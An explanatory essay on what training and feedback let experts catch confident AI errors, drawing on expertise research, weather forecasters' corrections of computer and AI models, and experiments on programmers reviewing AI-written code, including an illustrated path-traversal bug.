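# Which Professional Training Helps Experts Catch Confident AI Errors

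## What a person needs in order to learn to catch errors

A confident AI error is a wrong output with no sign of doubt in its wording, score or presentation. For example, a navigation app might direct a driver over a bridge that closed last week in the same voice it uses for every other turn. Organisations that use AI for serious work usually rely on a person to catch such errors before a decision is made. A radiologist looks over the software's reading of a scan, and a programmer reads the code that a model has written. Some of these people are good at it and some are not, and their professional training may explain much of the difference. Psychologists have debated since the 1950s when to trust a trained person's judgement, and much of what anyone can say about checking machines draws on that debate.

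Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The term comes from 1990s research on automated cockpits, but people show the same tendency when they pick a restaurant because a map app ranked it first, without reading any reviews. It can lead to commission errors, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it, as when a driver follows an app's directions past a clear no-entry sign. It can also lead to omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, as when someone sends a letter with "form" in place of "from" because the spell-checker didn't flag it.

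Automation complacency is checking a machine too little because it has usually been right. For example, someone might check every automatic meeting transcript in January, find almost nothing to correct, and by June forward them unread. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, but it takes a run of good results to develop, while automation bias can affect a newcomer on the first day.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act will soon set legal requirements for the people who oversee "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or form part of a medical device. Organisations that deploy these systems must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the words of the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Suppliers must enable the overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot anomalies, override the output and stay aware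 of automation bias. The consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 14* page describes this bias as a possible tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much.

Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the start at 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. It also softened a more general duty on employers, who once had to ensure that staff working with AI had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support its development. The law will therefore require competent overseers without specifying what makes them competent. The Act's list of what overseers need includes awareness of automation bias, but a person can know that people over-trust machines and still be unable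 to tell which outputs are wrong.

### Fire commanders, nurses and officer candidates

Naturalistic decision making is the study of how experienced people make decisions in real work, often by recognizing familiar patterns. The psychologist Gary Klein, one of its founders, began by studying officers who command crews at fires. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 firefighters, with an average of 23 years' experience, about one unusual incident each. Each officer first told the whole story. The interviewers then reconstructed the timeline and asked about each moment when the officer could have acted differently. Across all the interviews, there were 156 such moments. The interviewers found evidence that the officer had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of them. In over 80%, the officer had recognized a typical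 kind of situation and known a typical response.

Klein's group called this recognition-primed decision making. The commander thinks of a plausible action and imagines carrying it out to see whether it would work. If there is a problem, the commander adjusts the plan, and turns to another only if the first can't be fixed.

Fire Engineering's *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, a trade-press article, retells one of the cases. A crew sprayed water on flames in the corner of a living room, then moved the hose line and tried again, but neither attempt had any effect. The lieutenant noticed that the room had grown much hotter and strangely quiet, and he ordered everyone out without knowing why. The floor collapsed a minute after the crew had gathered in the street. The fire had violated the lieutenant's expectations, since a fire like that should yield to water and make noise.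 Catching a confident AI error looks like a similar skill, because nothing in the output signals trouble and the checker has to notice that something does not fit.

The study is limited by its reliance on what officers remembered and could put into words, and Klein and colleagues conceded that introspection gives no direct access to thought. They also recorded how commanders chose without measuring how often they chose well.

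*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes research by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter on neonatal intensive care nurses who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The tests provided an outside check on the nurses' judgment. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it. The researchers questioned them in detail about specific incidents and identified a set of signs, some of which were absent from the medical and nursing literature and a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and a training programme for newcomers followed. People who check for errors may likewise be able to pass on a skill they cannot explain, once someone has identified the cues they use.

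Daniel Kahneman, Klein's co-author, came from the opposing tradition of heuristics and biases, which combines the study of mental short cuts (heuristics) that lead people into systematic misjudgement with a sceptical view of experts. That scepticism goes back to a 1954 book in which the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas at predicting outcomes such as academic success or whether a patient would turn violent. The formulas used only part of the information that the clinicians had, but were more accurate in almost every case.

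Inconsistency is part of the trouble. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. The formula was almost always more accurate on new patients than the clinician it imitated. It was based only on that clinician's judgements, but it gave the same answer to the same profile every time.

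Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, while serving in a psychological research unit of the Israeli army. His duties included assessing candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt strongly that he knew each candidate and how the candidate would do in training and later in combat. Feedback from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but Kahneman felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this feeling the illusion of validity. The episode suggests that feedback alone does not cure error. The feedback was accurate, but the field tests probably contained very little he could have learned to use in predicting performance.

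### The conditions on which the two camps agreed

Kahneman and Klein spent several years looking for where they disagreed and found less disagreement than they had expected. Both accepted the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as simply recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a stored memory that supplies the answer. This definition implies two requirements for developing intuition.

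The environment has to offer valid cues, which are observable signs reliably related to what the person is trying to judge. There are very probably early signs that a building is about to collapse or that an infant will soon show obvious symptoms. Public information about a share price is unlikely to contain such cues, because traders would already have acted on them. The person also needs an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which Kahneman and Klein described as prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. An environment can have high validity even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker players often lose good bets, but poker still involves real skill because better bets win more often.

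Researchers who study expertise broadly share this view. In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler write that people need immediate and accurate feedback to learn from experience, and that experience can provide it only if the task is predictable. They also define expertise partly by superior, reproducible performance, which is a stricter test than the opinion of colleagues that Klein's field had mostly used.

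Valid cues and good feedback may not be enough for a checker to develop skill. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people with sufficient talent will eventually develop skill under these conditions. But they also mentioned baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn and still gave too much weight to how a player looked. It seems safer to treat the two conditions as necessary than as sufficient.

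They were firmer about confidence, which they thought a poor guide to accuracy. A correct intuition feels the same as a faulty one. People feel sure when the information in front of them is consistent, whatever its quality, so thin and repetitive evidence can make them very confident. The paper predates today's language models by more than a decade, but this point applies directly to AI. A fluent, well-organised answer is coherent by construction, and a checker who feels certain it is right may be responding only to that coherence. People also don't reliably check answers, even when checking is easy. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. "Ten cents" springs to mind as the price of the ball, and one addition shows that it is wrong (the answer is five). About half the students at leading American universities still gave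 a wrong answer, as did about 90% at some less selective ones.

Experts can also be skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein called this "fractionated expertise" and believed it was the norm. Weather forecasters, for example, predict routine temperature and rain better than hail. An auditor who is good with hard figures, such as the sums customers owe, may do much worse with softer signs of fraud. Professionals often cannot see where their skill ends, although Kahneman and Klein thought that people in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error had a better sense of this. Whether doctors are good at checking AI therefore has to be asked task by task.

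Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had studied the same problem by comparing whole professions. He proposed that competence depends on five things: knowledge of the field, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skill to make hard decisions, good decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. Researchers had neglected the task, and he thought this explained their conflicting findings about experts. Those who found that experts performed poorly had mostly studied judgements about human behaviour, as in clinical psychology, while those who found that experts performed well had studied static subjects such as physics.

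The evidence he reviewed showed expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. It showed poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well on some tasks and poorly on others. Experts tended to perform well when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when the material didn't change while they examined it.

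Shanteau compared professions on the judgements they make themselves, so his lists do not rank them by how well they check AI. Checking a judgement that a machine has already made is a different task. If experts can be good at some tasks in their field and poor at others, an accountant's place on the good list does not necessarily mean that accountants check AI well.

### Kind and wicked places to learn

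People can also get plenty of feedback and learn the wrong thing from it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth told the story of a physician in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was known for recognizing typhoid fever before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands and was giving his patients the disease.

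Hogarth called such a situation a wicked learning environment, one where feedback is missing or misleading, or where past cases differ systematically from later ones. A kind learning environment has plentiful, accurate feedback and past cases that resemble later ones. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the contrast more exact by separating the setting in which a person learns (L) from the target setting in which the person applies the lesson (T). It distinguishes six ways in which the information in the two settings can match or fail to match. Its running example is a personnel manager who has seen how test scores related to job performance among past applicants and now has to judge new ones. The right-hand column of the table applies the scheme to checking AI, which the paper does not discuss.

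| Case | How L and T relate | The personnel manager | A person checking AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, kind | L and T match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly | Every sort of error has come up in practice, each with a sure sign |
| B, kind | L and T match apart from random noise | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | The signs are the same as in practice, but sometimes mislead |
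| C, wicked | L is only part of T | Low scorers never got the job, so nobody knows how they would have done | The truth comes back only for outputs the checker rejected |
| D, wicked | T is only part of L | The best candidates have stopped applying, and the manager does not know it | An update has removed the crude errors, and the checker still looks for those |
| E, wicked | L and T overlap but differ systematically | New hires had excellent mentors, which lifted their performance | Colleagues act on whatever the checker approves, and later records seem to bear the approval out |
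| F, wicked | L and T have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance | The checker goes by polished prose, which has no bearing on the truth |

The typhoid doctor belongs under E, because his own actions produced the evidence he learned from. Case C is probably the most common problem for a checker. When a checker rejects an output, someone reviews it and finds out whether the objection was sound. But an error the checker misses may never be discovered, so the checker learns from successes and false alarms but not from missed errors.

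Kindness is a matter of degree, and a very noisy version of B can leave a person predicting worse than a mild version of C. The two need different remedies, because more cases help against noise but may do nothing about a systematic gap. People tend to assume that L and T match unless something forces them to reconsider, and Hogarth and colleagues pointed out that even someone who knows that cases are missing has no obvious way to correct for them.

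Most experts who now check AI output learned to catch errors by checking human work. A senior translator, for example, may have spent twenty years revising translations by juniors. Juniors make mistakes where the text is hard, and their difficulty shows in stiff word order or run-on sentences. Stiffness is then a valid cue, and the reviser learns to slow down when she sees it. But a machine translation can read beautifully and still omit a "not" that was in the original. Much of her skill still applies, since she can compare the two texts as well as ever, but she has lost the cue that told her where to look. This is case E. If she had relied on stiffness alone, it would be case F. How far machine errors differ from human ones will vary by trade, and only evidence can settle it, but years of catching colleagues' mistakes cannot count in full as practice at catching a machine's.

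AI systems also change, and their updates follow no regular schedule. Hogarth and colleagues thought changing environments were likely to be wicked unless people could learn the pattern of change, as they do with the seasons.

One remedy is to build a kind environment deliberately. Hogarth and Soyer tried this with probability problems that people usually get wrong. Participants watched simulated outcomes one after another, and their judgements were quite accurate. The nearest equivalent for AI checking is the planted error, a mistake that researchers or trainers insert to see whether people notice it. Because they know where each error is, they can tell people immediately what they caught or missed. But planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI really makes, or the training will have the same mismatch between L and T.

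### Counting catches and false alarms

Two rates describe how well a checker performs. The catch rate is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the checker rejects or corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that the checker rejects. Either rate can mislead on its own, because a checker who reads nothing can catch every error by rejecting everything or avoid every false alarm by approving everything. A high false-alarm rate may reflect algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice from a machine that one would accept from a person.

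The effect of a checker's catch rate and false-alarm rate depends on how often the machine is wrong. If the machine produces N outputs with an error rate e, a checker with catch rate c and false-alarm rate f will catch N × e × c errors, miss N × e × (1 − c), and wrongly reject N × (1 − e) × f correct outputs. Suppose a checker with a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% reads 1,000 outputs.

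| | Machine wrong 5% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 30 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 95 | 99 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 24% | 6% |

With the weaker machine, the checker throws out about three good outputs for every error caught. Leaving aside the checker's time, checking is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a false alarm. With the better machine, a miss has to do more than sixteen times as much harm. Misses are easily that harmful in some work, but in other work a checker of this quality would do more harm than good.

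The checker is equally skilled in both columns but learns different things from the work. Catches fall from thirty per thousand outputs to six, and the checker learns nothing from the four misses unless somebody discovers them later. Meanwhile, 99 of the checker's 105 objections turn out to be mistaken, and a sensible person who finds this out will object less. As the machine improves, its checker therefore gets less practice at catching errors and many reasons to let outputs pass. The assumption that the checker still catches 60% of errors is probably generous too, since the errors that remain after an improvement are likely to be harder to see.

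Kahneman and Klein saw part of this coming. They noted that algorithms outdo people where cues are weak, and also in very predictable settings, where an occasional lapse of attention is enough to put the human behind. They wanted algorithms to stay under human supervision all the same, while citing evidence that operators grow passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. (They used the term automation bias for this, though it sounds more like complacency.)

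Rare errors also make it hard to assess the checker. If a checker catches six out of ten errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 26% to 88%. If they catch thirty out of fifty, it narrows to about 45% to 74%. An employer who wants to know whether someone overseeing a good system is effective therefore has to either wait a long time for enough errors to occur or plant some.

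### Five questions for any profession

Professions differ on all of these points, and tasks within a profession often do too.

1. Are there valid cues? If a wrong output differs from a right one in no way that the checker can observe, experience will not help, however long it is.

2. How soon does the truth come back? A checker who learns the answer the same day can connect it with what the output looked like. After two years the connection has usually gone, and in some work nobody ever finds out.

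3. How often does the checker meet machine errors, and know them for what they are? Mistakes by colleagues are a partial substitute at best, and errors that pass unnoticed do not count as practice.

4. Can the checker test the output independently? Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern intuition, and a person who can run the program, look up the source or repeat the measurement depends on intuition much less. The test has to be cheap enough that people will actually carry it out, as the bat and the ball suggest.

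5. What does a miss or a false alarm cost the checker? The harm to a patient or a client may be enormous and still reach the checker late or never, while a false alarm brings extra work and an irritated colleague within the hour.

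## Weather forecasters correcting computer models

Weather forecasters get quicker and clearer feedback than people in almost any other profession. On every shift they look at computer forecasts, issue their own, and find out within hours or days which was closer. Their forecasts don't change the weather, so they can't make their own predictions come true as the typhoid doctor did. If quick, clear feedback makes people good at checking a computer's output, forecasters should be good at it.

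Forecasters start from computer output called guidance. Until recently, nearly all of it came from physics-based models, which use current observations to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Their errors look confident too, because a map that puts tomorrow's storm in the wrong state looks as finished as a correct one.

### Deciding when to depart from the guidance

*Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) describes how forecasters at the center, a national US office, worked in 2012. To forecast rain in the next 6 to 12 hours, they relied mainly on observations, looking for moisture, rising air and instability. For longer forecasts they relied more on models, and beyond 36 hours they almost always blended several of them.

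For temperatures three to seven days ahead, software first subtracted each model's usual error at each location. It kept a running estimate of that error, weighting the old estimate at 98% and the latest error at 2%. If a model had long been three degrees too warm in a valley, the software subtracted about three degrees. The forecasters then chose how much weight to give each model and edited the result by hand.

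Software handles recurring errors, leaving irregular ones to people. The Center's forecasters threw out flawed model runs, such as one with a spurious tropical cyclone that would distort the average. They also adjusted for errors that appear only in certain weather patterns and decided when to depart sharply from the guidance. Having several models helps because a forecaster can ask why one disagrees with the rest, but all the models can be wrong together.

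### How forecasts are scored

For rain probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect. Here are four invented days on which a forecaster could change the guidance:

| Day | Guidance | Forecaster | Rain? | Guidance, squared error | Forecaster, squared error |
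|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Tuesday | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Wednesday | 20% | 20% | No | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Thursday | 40% | 10% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | | 0.16 | 0.23 |

The forecaster made two good changes and one bad one, and finished about 38% worse than the guidance. Without the bad change, to Thursday's forecast, the forecaster would have finished about 31% better than the guidance. A checker scored this way learns that a bold correction has to be right much more often than not.

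The score also rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance of rain is q but states p can expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Forecasters therefore can't expect to improve their score by moving their stated probability away from what they believe and towards the guidance.

The Center measured temperature forecasts by the average size of the error in degrees. It measured heavy rain forecasts by the threat score, where higher is better. This score is the number of correct forecasts of heavy rain divided by the total of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms.

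Forecasters have received Brier scores for a long time. In an early National Weather Service trial, 26 local stations and six forecast centres made daily forecasts of the probability of rain from October to March and received their scores every month.

### Good probabilities, on familiar questions

Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from US trials and routine forecasts that forecasters could be well calibrated for both rain and temperature. In Denver in 1972–73, for example, two forecasters gave temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the actual temperature. The ranges did so 45% and 73% of the time, respectively.

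Two of their Denver colleagues instead assigned probabilities to temperature ranges of a fixed width, and were overconfident. They gave five-degree ranges an average probability of 60%, but the temperature fell inside them only 46% of the time.

*Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) reports a similar contrast in 771 sets of forecasts made by 14 St. Louis forecasters over one winter. The forecasters reliably estimated the average chance of rain at any one point in the area, which they did every day. Their estimates of the chance of rain at one or more of 20 gauges around the city were on average much too low, though that chance can never be lower than the chance at any single gauge and is often higher. The same people were forecasting the same weather, so knowledge of the atmosphere can't explain the difference. They had much less practice at the second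 kind of estimate, and many forecasters were unsure what the official probability meant. *Probability Forecasts* (Murphy and Winkler, 1974), a survey of 689 forecasters, recommended training in probability and statistics, along with practice at giving probabilities for more kinds of weather.

Well-calibrated forecasters know how often their own forecasts come true, but a checker has to know which of the machine's forecasts are wrong, so good calibration doesn't necessarily make someone a good checker. In the winter of 1972–73, nine forecasters in Great Falls, Montana, and six in Seattle gave a rain probability before seeing the computer's figure and another afterwards. The computer was slightly more accurate than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly less accurate in Seattle. The forecasters moved an average of 18% of the way towards its figure in Great Falls and 20% in Seattle, so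 they gave it about the same weight whether it was more or less accurate than they were. They saw the computer's figure after all their other information, which probably reduced its influence.

### What people added to the guidance

Novak and colleagues compared the Center's forecasts with several kinds of guidance, including Model Output Statistics (MOS) and ensembles. MOS corrects a model's output using past relationships between that output and the weather that followed. Ensembles combine many model runs to show how much the outcome could vary.

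| What people forecast | Guidance | How the human forecast compared |
|---|---|---|
| An inch or more of rain, next day | Two US models, over two decades | Threat score 20–40% better |
| An inch or more of rain, next day | European model, 2008–12 | Threat score 5–15% better |
| An inch or more of rain, next day | Corrected ensemble, 2012 | No significant difference |
| Three inches or more of rain, next day | European model, 2011–12 | Significantly better |
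| Three inches or more of rain, third day | All the main guidance, 2011–12 | No significant difference |
| Maximum temperature, days 3–7 | Latest MOS, 2007–12 | Average error 4–5% smaller |
| Maximum temperature, days 5–7 | Corrected European ensemble, 2012 | Significantly worse |

Human forecasters beat individual models fairly consistently. Some of their advantage on rain may have come from newer information, since the models' output was three to seven hours old when the human forecast went out. Their advantage on temperature is harder to explain this way, because they issued those forecasts four hours before the MOS figures they beat.

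The forecasters did not beat the best automated product for either rain or temperature. For temperatures five to seven days ahead, the Center's forecasts would have been more accurate if it had issued the corrected European ensemble unchanged. Single models had also sometimes beaten the forecasters. For rainfall of three inches or more on the third day, one of the US models did better in 2001 and 2003, and the European model did better in 2009.

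Forecasters continued to improve on the models even as the models got better. Their contribution to temperature forecasts fell over thirty years but recovered to about 5% in the last seven. In forecasting an inch of rain, they kept their lead over the US models while those models improved greatly, and they nearly doubled their lead over the European model in five years. Novak and colleagues, speaking from experience, credited a policy of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence was high.

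Large changes to the MOS temperature are the closest these records come to showing forecasters catching a confident error. Small changes reduced the error by about 5%, while changes of eight degrees Fahrenheit or more were usually in the right direction and reduced it by about 15%. So when forecasters thought the guidance was badly wrong, they were generally right. But these figures leave out the bad guidance they didn't change, so they can't be used to calculate what share of errors forecasters caught. MOS was also weaker than the best guidance available, and its large errors may have been easier to see.

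These figures are now dated. In December 2019 the Weather Prediction Center was still scoring its forecasters, but by then against the National Blend of Models, an automated combination of many models that is much harder to beat than a single model.

### Snellman's warning

Forecasters can improve on the computer's guidance only if they keep examining it. Leonard Snellman, chief of scientific services for the National Weather Service in the western United States, thought many had stopped. In *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977), he complained that a forecaster could come to work, accept the computer's forecast, put it into words and go home without using any meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because it was spreading slowly.

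He put much of the blame on incentives. Forecasters who departed from the guidance usually got criticised when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right. He also doubted that people who accepted the guidance on ordinary days could suddenly do better in a crisis, and compared them to athletes sent into a big game without practice.

His evidence of decline was thin. Forecasts for Chicago had got slightly worse over six years before improving again, and he admitted he needed more information to be confident of the cause. He tried to reverse the trend by having a weekly table sent to every forecast office in his region from December 1975. It ranked the offices by how far their Brier scores beat the guidance. The forecasters' lead had been narrowing for several years, but it widened that winter, and they issued the best rain probabilities the region had ever recorded.

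The forecasters had the same profession and education, so the change probably came from the new feedback and the competition. However, the evidence covers only one winter, Snellman was promoting the programme, and he had no similar region without the tables for comparison.

In a related trial at 16 airports, forecasters correctly predicted 28% of the occasions when cloud came below 1,000 feet, compared with 11% for the guidance. These figures leave out false alarms, and the two sets of forecasts scored about the same under the official scoring system, which Snellman thought missed differences that matter to pilots.

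Later evidence supports only part of his warning. Forecasters at the Weather Prediction Center were still making large, mostly correct changes to the guidance 35 years later, so they can't have been passing it all on unexamined. But accuracy scores are a poor way to detect the habit he feared, because a forecaster who copies a good forecast gets the same score as one who studies it carefully and rightly changes nothing. As guidance improves, the human contribution can also shrink even if forecasters are just as diligent.

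### Forecasters and AI weather models

AI weather models learn how the atmosphere tends to change from decades of records, instead of calculating the changes from physics. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs both kinds of model, and its AI model gets significantly better overall scores, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The same paper notes that forecasters need more than good scores to trust a model. They also want physically plausible output and weather patterns they recognise, though a wrong forecast can have both.

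The German weather service made an AI model called AICON operational in September 2025, alongside its physics-based model, ICON. Its forecasters compared AICON with other models almost daily, partly to learn how it behaves. *AICON* (2026) reports that they found it about as good as ICON for forecasts up to three days ahead. They also noticed that it tended to underpredict strong winds, sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains on rain, and produced smoother maps.

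Measurements confirmed the smoothness. Developers often train AI weather models to minimise squared error, which encourages blurring. If a sharp forecast puts a storm in slightly the wrong place, the error counts twice, once where the storm occurred and once where the forecast put it. A blurred forecast has a smaller error, but it also flattens the peaks. The German forecasters had noticed a real weakness, which suggests that experienced people can learn how a new kind of model tends to behave. However, their evaluation used no quantitative measures, so we don't know how many individual failures they would have caught in time.

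Some of what forecasters know about physics-based models carries over to AI models. Both German models, ICON and AICON, made Typhoon Sinlaku too weak in April 2026, and AICON's version was the weaker of the two. A forecaster used to strengthening ICON's cyclones would have corrected AICON in the right direction, but probably not by enough. AICON's early success with the typhoon's track, however, would have misled a forecaster who came to trust it. AICON predicted the track better than ICON on 9 and 10 April, while the storm was fairly weak. The storm then intensified rapidly, and by 12 April part of AICON's predicted track lay outside the range of the physics-based ensemble.

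Other errors were new. In forecasts more than about three days ahead, AICON repeatedly produced unrealistically heavy rain at the same points along coastlines. A forecaster who knows about this fault can easily spot it on a map, but the German forecasters mainly evaluated forecasts up to three days ahead, so they had less practice with the forecasts where it appears.

AICON's forecasts also change less from one run to the next than ICON's. The paper suggests that forecasters may find such a model more trustworthy. That trust could be misplaced, because a model can repeat the same mistake in every run. A forecaster who treats disagreement between runs as a warning would get fewer warnings from AICON, even on days when it was no more accurate than ICON.

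AI models can correctly predict weather unlike anything in their training data, so unusual weather alone is not a good reason to distrust them. In January 2025 a snowstorm broke records on the US Gulf Coast, and the European AI model's training data contained nothing comparable. The model still predicted the storm ten days ahead, earlier than its physics-based counterpart, and a forecaster who rejected the prediction as impossible would have been wrong. However, this is only one case, and the model's developers selected it. A study cited in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models do better on record-breaking extremes. Forecasters therefore have reason to be more careful with AI models in such weather, but they still need evidence about the particular storm before rejecting a forecast.

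Forecasters seem to apply their old habits of judgement to the new models. *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology*, a survey of forecasters and researchers at a US severe-weather exercise in 2021, found few differences between how they judged machine-learning products and other guidance. Weather services could test whether those habits work as well on AI models by keeping a weekly table like Snellman's that scored forecasters against the AI model. The table would also need to count the bad forecasts they let through.

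## Programmers reviewing code written by AI

Programming is a kind learning environment for errors that tests reveal but a wicked one for errors that go unnoticed. Unlike weather forecasters, who find out how every forecast turned out, programmers find out about some errors within seconds and about others months later or never. A compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer. But if nobody wrote a test for a particular case, the code can handle that case wrongly and still look finished. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and a misread requirement until a customer complains.

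Much of the code that programmers now check comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands by themselves. In a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers, cited in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), 68% used coding agents at work every day. The agents seldom show doubt. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses real working sessions and reports that agents stopped to ask the user a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

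### Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Suppose a website lets its users open files in one folder, called /safedir, and must keep them out of the rest of the computer. An AI writes this function in Python:

```python
def open_file(path):
    if path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return open(path)
    return None
```

The programmer tests the function with one file inside the folder and one outside (the first two rows of the table), and it passes both.

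| Path the user asks for | What should happen | What the function does |
|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | Open the file | Opens it |
| /etc/passwd | Refuse | Refuses |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | Refuse | Opens /etc/passwd |
| /safedir-old/salaries.txt | Refuse | Opens it |

Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so the third path enters /safedir and leaves again. The fourth leads to a different folder whose name starts with the same letters. Anyone who tried either path would see the fault at once, but ordinary users have no reason to try them. A safer function would work out where the path leads, then check that the destination is inside /safedir.

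### Early experiments

The folder task comes from an experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The 47 participants, two thirds of them undergraduates, attempted five programming tasks with security pitfalls. Of the participants, 33 had an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 did not. Everyone could run code and search the web. On the folder task, 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without. On a database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote code that would let an attacker insert commands, compared with 7% of the others.

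The assisted group nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. One participant wrote tests that checked only whether the AI's code worked, saw them pass and submitted an insecure answer.

The evidence on training was borderline. Across all five tasks, people who had taken a security class wrote somewhat more secure code (p = 0.049). The pattern for years of programming (p = 0.059) and the overall difference between the groups with and without AI (p = 0.056) both narrowly missed significance. People with security experience also copied the AI's output less often on some tasks, including the database task, where they copied 7% of its outputs, compared with 25% for everyone else.

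Programmers can be overconfident about the security of their code even when they don't use AI. In the experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), no participant wrote a fully secure solution, with or without an AI assistant, but most in both groups believed they had. Less experienced programmers judged their own code less accurately, but the difference was not significant.

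In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and had other contractors from the same pool review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. AI critics still caught substantially more of the bugs than the human reviewers did, but also raised more false or trivial objections. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' misses mainly to short reviews, and then to gaps in knowledge, such as of a particular software library. They treated the contractors as one group, so the comparison doesn't show whether the more senior ones did better.

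### Silent errors in newer experiments

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, compared silent errors with visible ones. They asked 36 programmers, aged 19 to 35, to complete six small Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants could run the code on their own inputs, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

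Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Participants who rated themselves beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Only six people were beginners and seven were advanced, so these rates are rough. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which suggests that knowing how to program helped more than being used to the tool.

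Feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had actually worked. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. But everyone got this feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice with the tasks.

In another experiment, programmers judged AI-written assertions, mainly by reading them. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result and raises an error if it isn't. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short, correct functions. Each came with an assertion by an older OpenAI model, and about half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones. This was better than chance,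 since rejecting assertions at random would have removed right and wrong ones at about the same rate. Their confidence averaged about four out of five whether they were right or not.

One function listed the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the AI's assertion required [1, 1]. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. Running the assertion once on a list with a repeated number would have exposed the mistake.

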